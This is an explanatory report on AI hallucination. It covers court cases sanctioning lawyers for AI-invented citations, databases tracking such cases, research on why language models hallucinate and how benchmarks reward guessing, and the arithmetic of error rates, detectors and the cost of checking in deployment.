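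Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of errors. At least 13 of the cases in the brief did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words that Feldman had quoted. Feldman replied that he couldn't verify some citations because he had given up an expensive database subscription, and he asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused. Feldman then falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the problem, so MacMull reported it himself on 26 June. The final count was 14 invented cases out of 60.

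Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not penalise him. In his answer, he compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and argued that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata*. The answer included a quotation that appeared to come from the *Mata* ruling but came from a law firm's article about it. On 18 July Failla warned him that new technology did not excuse him from checking whether a case exists.

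On 8 August Feldman submitted another brief, which cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, 908 F.3d 49. That citation points to page 49 of volume 908 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, which contains an unrelated criminal appeal. Feldman had meant a New York consumer case with a similar name, which he had cited correctly earlier in the lawsuit. He defended the error with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search. The first result was the case he had meant, but he pointed to the third, which had a different citation and concerned credit reporting.

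At a hearing on 22 August, Feldman described his method under oath. He had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with AI features, and had then put the first brief through three rounds of AI review, the first with vLex and the second with a citation checker called Paxton AI. He suggested that these reviews had introduced the false citations, which he had mistaken for corrections. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, but he said he didn't have time to go.

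Failla did not believe most of this. She concluded that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had never verified them. She added that even if his account were true, he would have broken the rules by submitting cases he hadn't read.

On 5 February 2026 she struck out Affable's papers and entered a default judgment against it, leaving the amount of damages for later. Affable lost without a decision on its arguments because American courts generally hold clients responsible for what their lawyers do.

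Feldman's own bill followed on 9 October. According to *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the two rulings, MacMull asked for $43,086.59 in fees and costs, at $575 an hour. Failla reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman worked alone and had limited means, and awarded $38,877.59. These figures imply about 73 hours of work, including the time MacMull spent preparing the request.

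### What a lookup would have caught

Three rounds of AI review failed to catch invented citations that a simple lookup would probably have caught. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit. One compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find.

A lookup by citation number alone could fail to catch the invented *Himmelstein v. Comcast*, because its citation, 908 F.3d 49, points to a real page. Someone has to compare the case name as well. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same numbers.

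### Three rulings from 2026

In *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal decided on 30 March, the opening brief cited two cases that did not exist and included an invented quotation. Danuta Dec's lawyer said that she had never used AI and had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she couldn't find. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the appeal judges found her denial plausible because the errors were few and mainly supported a point that nobody disputed. If she did copy the passage, the false citations passed from one brief to another, much as programmers copied install commands for packages that did not exist.

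The government's lawyers had also missed the errors, and the judges said that this concerned them, though less than the errors themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) points out that the judges did not create a formal duty to check an opponent's brief. The judges publicly admonished Dec's lawyer and imposed no other penalty.

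The citations at issue in *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue* were mostly to real cases. Antonio Miller, who represented himself, had sued over the collection of taxes linked to his restaurant. When a magistrate judge recommended dismissing his claims, he filed objections. Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) reports that some of his citations named the wrong court, while others identified a case correctly but misdescribed the decision. He reported the opposite of one ruling's actual outcome. On 30 September Judge Nina Wang struck out the objections, refused to let him file corrected ones, and ordered him to explain why she should not formally penalise him. She had not decided whether to do so when Greenberg Traurig wrote about the case in early November.

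In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation case between a video-game journalist and an online content creator, the defendant's lawyer admitted that he had used AI to find cases and had not checked them. One of the cases did not exist. A magistrate judge warned him that further errors would bring sanctions. On 2 October, Judge Margo Brodie held that the lawyer had broken the rules, but she let the warning stand. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026), she could overturn the warning only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law, and she said that the magistrate judge could well have punished the lawyer.

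| Case | False material | Who raised it | Was AI involved? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flycatcher* | 14 invented cases and false quotations, then more false citations | Another defendant's lawyer | Lawyer admitted some use | Default judgment, and $38,877.59 in fees and costs |
| *Dec* | Two invented cases and a false quotation | The judges | Lawyer denied it | Public admonishment |
| *Miller* | Wrong courts and misdescribed cases | The judge | Judge suspected it | Objections struck out, with sanctions undecided |
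| *Mercante* | One invented case and other citation errors | The opponent | Lawyer admitted it | Warning |

### The duty to verify

Rule 11 of the US federal court rules makes lawyers responsible for every document they file. A lawyer who files a brief certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the rule requires lawyers at least to read what they rely on and confirm that the cases exist and are valid.

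A lawyer can break this rule without using a chatbot. The judges in *Dec* admonished a lawyer who, as far as they could tell, might not have used AI. Failla objected to Feldman's methods of research and checking, his refusal to verify what he filed, and his evasive answers afterwards, but said she had no objection to AI in legal research.

Judges treat signs of AI drafting as evidence that nobody checked a document. In the LiveVideo litigation in New York, one filing still contained a line introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The plaintiff's lawyer had let other people file papers under his login. The National Law Review reports that the court awarded $85,056 in fees and costs because the filings were repetitive, defied an earlier order and contained fabricated material.

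Ignorance is a weak defence for a lawyer who has good reason to suspect that a case is fake. Judge Failla was acting on her own initiative, so she had to find bad faith, but it was enough that Feldman knew the citations were false or consciously avoided finding out. She had told him about the risk herself by the time of his second and third filings.

What lawyers do after someone finds the error also affects the penalty. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports a $2,500 sanction in *Fletcher v. Experian* for false citations followed by evasive answers. The judges said the lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty had she been more open. Dec's lawyer apologised and received an admonishment. Much also depends on the judge. In *Mercante*, a lawyer who had cited an invented case and admitted that he hadn't checked it received a warning.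 The size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to how many false statements a brief contained.

Some courts also regulate AI use directly. The federal court in Colorado has required a certification about AI use since December 2025, and Miller's objections lacked one. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court instead required filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate. That rule covers every false citation, whether or not AI produced it.

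### Charlotin's database

Charlotin, who teaches at two universities in Paris, started his database in April 2025 because he wanted to know whether hallucinations were a problem in court. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases from around the world, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), up from 1,455 in mid-May.

An entry is normally a decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

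Hicks wrote in November that most cases worldwide involved people representing themselves, while more than 800 involved lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The rest mostly involved others, such as expert witnesses and judges. A separate database described in Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move* lists 295 Australian cases, 81% of which involved people representing themselves.

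Many of the recorded cases did not lead to a fine or discipline. Vaquill found that Charlotin had marked 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers as leading to a professional sanction. Charlotin recorded a payment of more than $1 in 158 of the 587, with a median of $3,000. Only 117 entries listed the AI tool. About half of those listed ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 listed a product sold to lawyers.

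### Why the count is not an error rate

An error rate would be the number of AI-assisted filings with hallucinations divided by the number of all AI-assisted filings. Nobody counts all AI-assisted filings, and Charlotin's database covers only some of those with hallucinations. A filing is included only if someone notices the error, a judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision.

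Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and the database records a tenth of those, or 200. The next year they file 300,000, the error rate falls to 1%, and the database records a fifth of the faulty briefs, or 600. The number of new entries has tripled even though the error rate has halved.

Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* reports a study by two doctoral students, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, of 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. They detected AI-generated text in almost none of the complaints from 2019 to late 2022, but in 18% of the federal complaints they sampled from early 2026. These figures don't establish how many briefs were prepared with AI, which is needed to calculate how often AI use leads to invented citations. Complaints usually cite far fewer cases than briefs do, detectors make mistakes,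 and a lawyer can find cases with a chatbot but write the brief without it.

The same problem affects comparisons between lawyers and people who represent themselves. In recent years, self-represented people outside prison have brought about 17% of federal civil cases, but they account for 59% of US entries in the database. They may make more errors when they use AI, or they may use it more. The database also includes state courts, where people often appear without a lawyer.

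Detection has changed as well. Judges and opponents now know what to look for, lawyers can check whole briefs with Westlaw or Lexis, and the *Flycatcher* award gives opponents a financial reason to investigate. Charlotin's search has probably affected the count too. US entries in his database rose from 37 for 2024 to 524 for 2025, according to Langham (2026), but he didn't start it until April 2025, and older cases may be harder to find.

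The number of relevant decisions varies by source. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database, 889 with a warning label on Lexis and 797 with one on Westlaw.

The quarterly totals fell in 2026 from 462 to 435 and then 376, and the fourth quarter had 117 cases when Robert wrote. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and he thinks there aren't many cases overall. Both claims are plausible, but recent totals are likely to rise. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November. If the quarters go by decision date, at least 33 of those cases were decided before October. Decisions also come months after the filings, so a fall in 2026 partly reflects briefs from 2025.

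The kind of error may be changing too. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 recorded errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Invented cases are the easiest to notice, so their share of all errors, recorded or not, is probably lower. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) notes that the judges in *Fletcher* had already seen a shift towards false quotations and misstatements of law. In HalluHard, search also shifted GPT-5.2's errors away from invented sources. If briefs change in the same way, the quarterly totals could fall while just as many false statements reach the courts unnoticed.

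## Why models still hallucinate

Wrong answers have become rarer since 2020, but current models still give some in every setting researchers have studied. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the best-known explanation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in May 2026. Three of the four researchers work or used to work at OpenAI. The team argues that the first stage of training makes some errors unavoidable, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Later stages are supposed to remove these errors but don't fully succeed, partly because most tests reward guessing.

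### Producing valid text and recognising it

The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token and produces a base model. Kalai and colleagues compare the base model's task with one that sounds easier, deciding whether a finished statement is valid. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the researchers assume is true, and the other half are plausible false statements picked at random.

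Any language model can do the second task, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is higher than 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the base model's output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that the model labels wrongly ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
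- |V| is the number of possible valid texts and |E| the number of possible false ones.
- δ is a measure of poor calibration. It covers all the texts that the model labels valid, and it is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the kind of text it learned from.

Suppose the only question is the birthday of Marlock's librarian. People who write about her always give the right date, but none of their writing was in the model's training data. There are 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. The table applies the theorem to three possible models.

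| What the model answers | Labelled wrongly | δ | Lowest possible error rate under the theorem | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 365 dates equally often | 50% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the right date | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels them all invalid. That is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half of the test. The second model can't recognise the right date either, but it makes no errors because it never gives a date. This is consistent with the theorem because δ is at its maximum, since the model always produces an answer that nobody writing about the librarian ever gave.

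Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a base model gave the texts above the threshold too much probability in total, lowering all their probabilities together would improve its predictions, which training rewards. A chart in OpenAI's preprint shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The theorem therefore mainly limits base models. Developers can get below the limit by training an assistant to abstain more often than people do in ordinary text.

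### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate a base model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. Their method goes back to Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. A base model has to guess these dates and will almost always be wrong, so it should make errors on at least 20% of birthday facts.

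In this argument, the model makes its errors about people missing from the training text. It may well remember a birthday it saw once. The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If a text gives Einstein's birthday 80 times and 20 other people's birthdays once each, single mentions make up 20% of the statements, but 20 of the 21 people are mentioned only once. The predicted error rate applies when users ask about each birthday as often as the text mentions it.

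The full result, Theorem 3, subtracts three corrections from the share of single mentions (sr):

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *N* is the number of training statements, |E| is 364, and the limit holds with a probability of at least 99%. If δ is zero and sr is 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million statements and 18.9% for a billion. "At least 20%" is therefore an approximation for very large amounts of text. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship.

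The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves the result by treating a person's birthday that isn't in the training data as if it were chosen at random after training. This is valid because the finished model would be the same whatever the date was. The model can't have any advantage in recognising the date, so on average it labels half of the test statements about that person wrongly.

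Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve hallucination. A calibrated base model learns to write the phrase about as often as people do. But people who write that they don't know a birthday are describing their own ignorance, which has little to do with what is missing from the model's training data.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better than "I don't know".

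A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and an abstention scores zero, the average score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is above zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is higher than

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

A penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, gives a threshold of 50%. A penalty of 3 raises it to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

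Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' questions out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with hallucinations could get 5 or 6. They argue that one more test of hallucination would make little difference as long as developers choose between models using scores like these.

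One proposed remedy is to keep the popular tests but state the penalty for a wrong answer in every question. No single penalty suits every use, since misstating how many people a lift can carry does more harm than expanding an acronym incorrectly. A model given the penalty can adjust how readily it answers, as students do in exams that deduct marks for errors.

### The SimpleQA experiment

To show how scoring can discourage a developer from reducing hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method of reducing them on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. A model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first; otherwise it abstains. In February 2026 they tested four models with and without this check, first with no mention of scoring and then with the scoring rule stated in the question.

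The next table gives the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

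The check removed about two to four wrong answers for every right answer it removed. Most users would presumably welcome that, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank all four models lower for using the check.

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. The scores below are average points per question.

| Model | No penalty stated, without the check | With it | Penalty of 1 stated, without the check | With it |
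|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check now improved every score. With no penalty, however, the model used it only to choose the better of its two answers and never abstained. The small gains in that column show that a second attempt helps a little, but they are not evidence that abstaining no longer lowers the score.

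Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question included the rule. But the models were still overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining from every question.

A comparison of two smaller models gives some idea of how much abstaining can lower a model's accuracy score. When the questions didn't mention scoring, GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, got 16.0% right and o4-mini got 20.6%. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9, so about one in eleven of its extra guesses was right. GPT-5-mini had good reason to abstain on those questions, although doing so made it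 look like the weaker model.

The experiment shows that common scoring methods penalise a useful safeguard. It doesn't measure how much those methods have contributed to hallucination in existing models, which would require training similar models under different scoring rules. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate on AA-Omniscience also suggests that a developer can train a model to abstain often even though right-or-wrong tests are still common.

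### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the stronger claim that no training method can eliminate hallucination. Its proof uses diagonalisation, which the example below illustrates with three models and three yes-or-no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model B | No | **No** | Yes |
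| Model C | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Right answers | No | Yes | No |

The right answer to each question is the opposite of the answer in bold, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The same construction works for an infinite list of models and questions, as long as a computer program could generate the list. The list can include each model at every stage of its training, so for any model there is some set of right answers that it will never fully reproduce, however much data it learns from.

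Xu and colleagues choose these right answers specifically to defeat the models, so the answers need not resemble the facts about birthdays or court cases. A second theorem extends the result to infinitely many questions but doesn't establish a high error rate. A model that erred only on questions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many errors, but only seven in the first million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position in its title. It also notes that another proof of inevitability, by Banerjee and colleagues, uses essentially the same diagonal argument.

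The 2025 preprint from OpenAI argues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Its counterexample is a system that answers questions stored in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it would be too limited for most people to use as their only assistant.

Xu and colleagues had already acknowledged that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate. Their claim is about general problem solvers, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data. They also state that their main theorem doesn't apply when a model receives outside knowledge, for example from a database. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. A narrow system can avoid hallucination by abstaining, and neither paper shows that a system can answer every kind of question without error.

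The proofs depend on different assumptions.

| Result | What it assumes | Where it gives little or no information |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 (Kalai and colleagues) | The training text is free of errors, and every plausible text is either valid or false | Models that later training has made poorly calibrated |
| Theorem 3 (Kalai and colleagues) | The answers also follow no pattern, and there is one way to write each of them | Facts that the training text repeats often |
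| Inevitability (Xu and colleagues) | The model learns only from questions paired with answers, each question has one correct output, and the truth can be anything a computer could calculate | Models that abstain or use outside knowledge |

Xu and colleagues also identify tasks that no existing model has time to do properly. One is to list every string of *n* letters made up of As and Bs. There are eight such strings of three letters, but more than a billion of 30. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain errors on problems a model can compute, such as copying a date from an article.

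### Errors that rephrasing corrects

A model can also fail to produce a fact it did learn. Kim and colleagues looked for such failures by asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B the same factual questions in different ways. They wrote up to 30 paraphrases of each question and varied the instructions and the settings for picking tokens, without adding information. They then put each question that a model had first failed to answer correctly into one of three groups. For the second column below, one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

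| Result of asking again | No invitation to abstain | With an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer (semantic illusion) | 62% | 64% |
| Never right and never uncertain (confabulation) | 36% | 4% |
| Never right, but uncertain at least once | 2% | 32% |

The invitation turned most confabulations into expressions of uncertainty. This fits the argument that models guess partly because nobody has told them that abstaining is acceptable. But a single "I don't know" among all the versions put a question in the last group, so the 32% doesn't measure how often the models would abstain in normal use.

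An error also counted as a semantic illusion if the model gave just one right answer, and some of these answers may have been lucky guesses. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of being right, at least one of ten guesses would be right 40% of the time, and at least one of 30 would be right 79% of the time. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. The 62% therefore probably overestimates the share of errors that involved facts the models had learned.

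Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, showing each method only the original question, without the invitation. The seven methods that estimate the model's uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Only methods that supply outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%. They still did better on semantic illusions, possibly because the added material often didn't contain the missing fact.

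These results suggest rewording the question first, because that takes little effort, and searching for outside information if the error persists. The evidence comes from two fairly small models answering questions from memory, so larger models may respond differently.

Repeating a question is more likely to expose an error when the wrong answer varies more. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, although the instructions were to answer only if the date was known. The check in the SimpleQA experiment would probably have caught this, but it would have missed many of the invented packages that Spracklen and colleagues recorded, because the same false name often appeared in every run.

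### Signals inside the model

A detector can also examine activations, the internal values the model computes to predict its next token. They don't appear in the output, but they may contain information about whether the answer is right.

Kim and colleagues compared detectors that use different signals. Those that rely on an answer's wording were best at finding expressions of uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations, which by definition contain none. Methods that compare the meanings of several answers did best at correcting semantic illusions. Detectors that use activations or other internal values found confabulations more often than methods based on wording or agreement between answers. Each group contained only a few methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group, so the differences may partly reflect the quality of particular methods.

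If this result holds for larger models, a confident false answer can leave a trace inside the model even when nothing in the text shows that it is false. The trace may come from the familiarity of a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) studies how hallucination relates to models' awareness of what they know about particular people and things. But familiarity alone would be an unreliable guide, because a model could recognise a famous judge's name without having learned which opinions she wrote, and the familiar name might make a confident guess more likely.

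### How the explanations fit the cases

The rarity of the facts involved is a good explanation for many of the errors in code. In Jain and colleagues' test, GPT-4o called common functions correctly far more often than rare ones. Some invented package names are harder to explain this way. Models kept recommending `huggingface-cli` even though the real package, `huggingface_hub`, is widely used and named in a lot of public code.

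Citations also fit the theory only partly. Kalai and colleagues point out that authors publicise their work on web pages, in CVs and in reference lists, so few publications should appear just once in training text, yet models often invent references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Court decisions may fit the theory better, because many minor cases probably appear in few texts, and no pattern connects the parties' names with a volume and page number. Lawyers may also ask for a supporting case that doesn't exist, and a model rewarded for attempting every question is likely to invent one.

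Neither explanation works well for a summary that contradicts its source. If an article gives the cause of some damage as a burst pipe and the summary gives it as a fire, the right answer was in the prompt, so it doesn't matter how rare the fact was in training. A model that is unsure of the cause can also leave it out, so it has less reason to guess than in an exam. A version of Theorem 1 that includes prompts covers such errors. It implies that a well-calibrated model must often write unfaithful summaries if it is poor at telling them from faithful ones and the possible unfaithful summaries far outnumber the faithful ones. But it doesn't explain why a model would fail to recognise a contradiction when the article is in its prompt.

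A letter-counting example in the preprint is a closer parallel. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. The error came from how the model processed its input, and a better procedure fixed it. Contradictory summaries may have similar causes, but spelling out a word won't correct a misreading of an article.

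Outdated answers, such as Copilot naming Francis as the current pope after his death, need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues assume that training text is valid, but text that was valid in 2024 may be false a year later. Search can supply newer information, but they point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### Memory, search and documents

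If most hallucinations had a single cause, a model that did well on one kind of task should usually do well on the others. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on four kinds of task: answering from memory, answering with a search tool, writing long answers based on a document, and answering questions about images. The table shows the percentage of accurate answers for six of the models on the first three kinds of task.

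| Model | Memory | Search | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between scores is 0.28 for memory and documents, 0.23 for memory and search, and 0.04 for search and documents. Fifteen models are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero. Gemini 3 Pro was near the top on all three tasks, but a model's score on one task was generally a poor guide to its score on another.

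Abstentions also lower these scores. Claude 4 Sonnet answered only 20.4% of the memory questions correctly, partly because it often declined to answer. The search scores are close, with 12 of the 15 models between 60% and 75%, so small differences can change the ranking. Google created the test and its models ranked first and second overall, although Kaggle, which Google owns, runs the evaluations and keeps some of the questions private.

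On the image questions, a single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model's errors were omissions or contradictions. An answer counted as accurate only if it included the essential facts and contradicted nothing in the reference notes, the image or common knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro included the essential facts more often than GPT-5.1 (68.4% of answers against 58.3%) but avoided contradictions less often (57.3% against 65.0%).

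Missing training data probably doesn't explain many of the models' failures on the memory questions. Cheng and colleagues used only answers that Wikipedia states explicitly, since developers almost certainly train on it. Even so, 13 of the 15 models answered fewer than 60% correctly. The questions were hard by design, because the researchers favoured less popular topics and kept questions that several open models had failed. But if the answers were in the training data, many of the failures must come from what the models retained or could retrieve, or from their decisions to abstain.

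Because the correlations are weak, a buyer is better off testing a model on the task it will do. For example, o3 had the fourth-highest memory score of the 15 models but was the second worst at answering from documents.

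## What a remaining error rate means for deployment

A buyer who tests a model on its intended task will usually find some errors. Whether an error rate of 1% or 5% is acceptable depends partly on how many errors it would produce at the expected volume of use, and partly on whether anyone is likely to catch them.

### Small error rates in long documents

Suppose a model writes a market report with 30 factual claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance that the report contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an error rate of 0.17% per claim, or about one in 585.

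At the same error rate, fewer reports contain an error when several errors have a common cause. Suppose the 30 claims come from ten tables, three from each, and the model misreads 1% of tables and gets all three claims wrong when it does. Only about 10% of reports then contain an error. A reader who finds one false claim also has good reason to recheck the whole table.

The same error rate is riskier when errors are correlated. If 1,000 customers each ask a chatbot a different question, and each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the company can expect about ten wrong answers and will rarely see more than 20. If all 1,000 ask the same question and receive the same answer, there is a 99% chance that none of the answers are wrong and a 1% chance that all of them are. The average is ten in both cases, but a company can plan more easily for about ten wrong answers than for a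 small chance of 1,000.

Asking a second model to check the first helps less when both tend to make the same mistakes, as the models in Churilov's test did when they invented package names.

### What a detector leaves behind

Suppose a company produces 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain a hallucination. It runs them through a detector that catches 80% of the hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. That catch rate is close to what Vectara reported for its commercial detector.

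| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

If a reviewer then corrects every hallucination among the flagged summaries, the 10 that the detector missed remain, and the hallucination rate falls from 5% to 1%. At five minutes per summary, the reviewer spends about 11 hours on the 135 flagged ones, compared with 83 hours to read all 1,000. Reviewing only the flagged summaries is a good choice if the company can tolerate the 10 remaining hallucinations.

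As the model improves, a larger share of the detector's alarms are false. If only 10 of 1,000 summaries contained hallucinations, the same detector would catch 8, miss 2 and raise 99 false alarms. More than nine in ten alarms would then be false, and a reviewer who has dismissed a dozen in a row may stop reading carefully.

Reviewers also miss errors. If the reviewer in the first example overlooked 40% of the hallucinations in the flagged summaries, 16 would get through, along with the 10 that the detector missed. The company would then have removed fewer than half of the original 50.

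### When the more cautious model is the better one

On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 68 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, while Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 59 right and 5 wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *L* points, Fable scores 68 − 22*L* and Carbon 59 − 5*L*. The scores are equal when *L* is about 0.53, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

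| Cost of a wrong answer (*L*) | Fable 5.1 | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.53 | 56 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 44 |
| 9 | −130 | 14 |

Choosing Fable means getting 26 more answers per 100 questions, but only about a third of those extra answers are right. That would make it a poor choice for a nurse checking a dose.

The calculation assumes that an abstention causes no loss. If staff have to look up each question the model declines, and each lookup causes a loss equal to a tenth of the value of a right answer, the break-even penalty rises from 0.53 to about 0.7. A buyer should also repeat the calculation with results from its own questions.

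### What it costs to check an answer

The time needed to check an output varies greatly between tasks. The times below are rough estimates, except for the doctor's note figure, which comes from a simulation cited in *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded appointments.

| Output | How to check it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Package name | Look it up in the registry | Seconds |
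| Call to a function | Run a type checker or an existing test | Seconds to minutes |
| Case citation | Look up the number and compare the case name | About a minute |
| Doctor's note | Compare it with the appointment and correct it | 4.5 minutes on average |
| Legal proposition | Read the case and check that no later court has overruled it | Minutes to hours |
| Research finding | Read the sources, or repeat the analysis or experiment | Hours to months |

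A short answer can take a long time to check, even when it turns out to be right. A lawyer may have to read two opinions to confirm the six-word sentence "The court later reversed this decision". *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper about AI in research, points out that the length of an output does not show how long it takes to check. The time depends on how new the claim is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows about the subject and what could go wrong.

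Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formula for the error rate above which checking is worthwhile. The formula divides the average time needed to find an error by the time saved by catching it, which is the time lost if the error escapes minus the time needed to fix it. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to fix, and its consequences take ten hours to deal with if nobody notices it. The threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If a draft has an error with probability *q*, the first minute of checking has a probability of about *q*/5 of finding it and saving 590 minutes. On average, that minute saves more time than it takes if *q* is above 0.85%.

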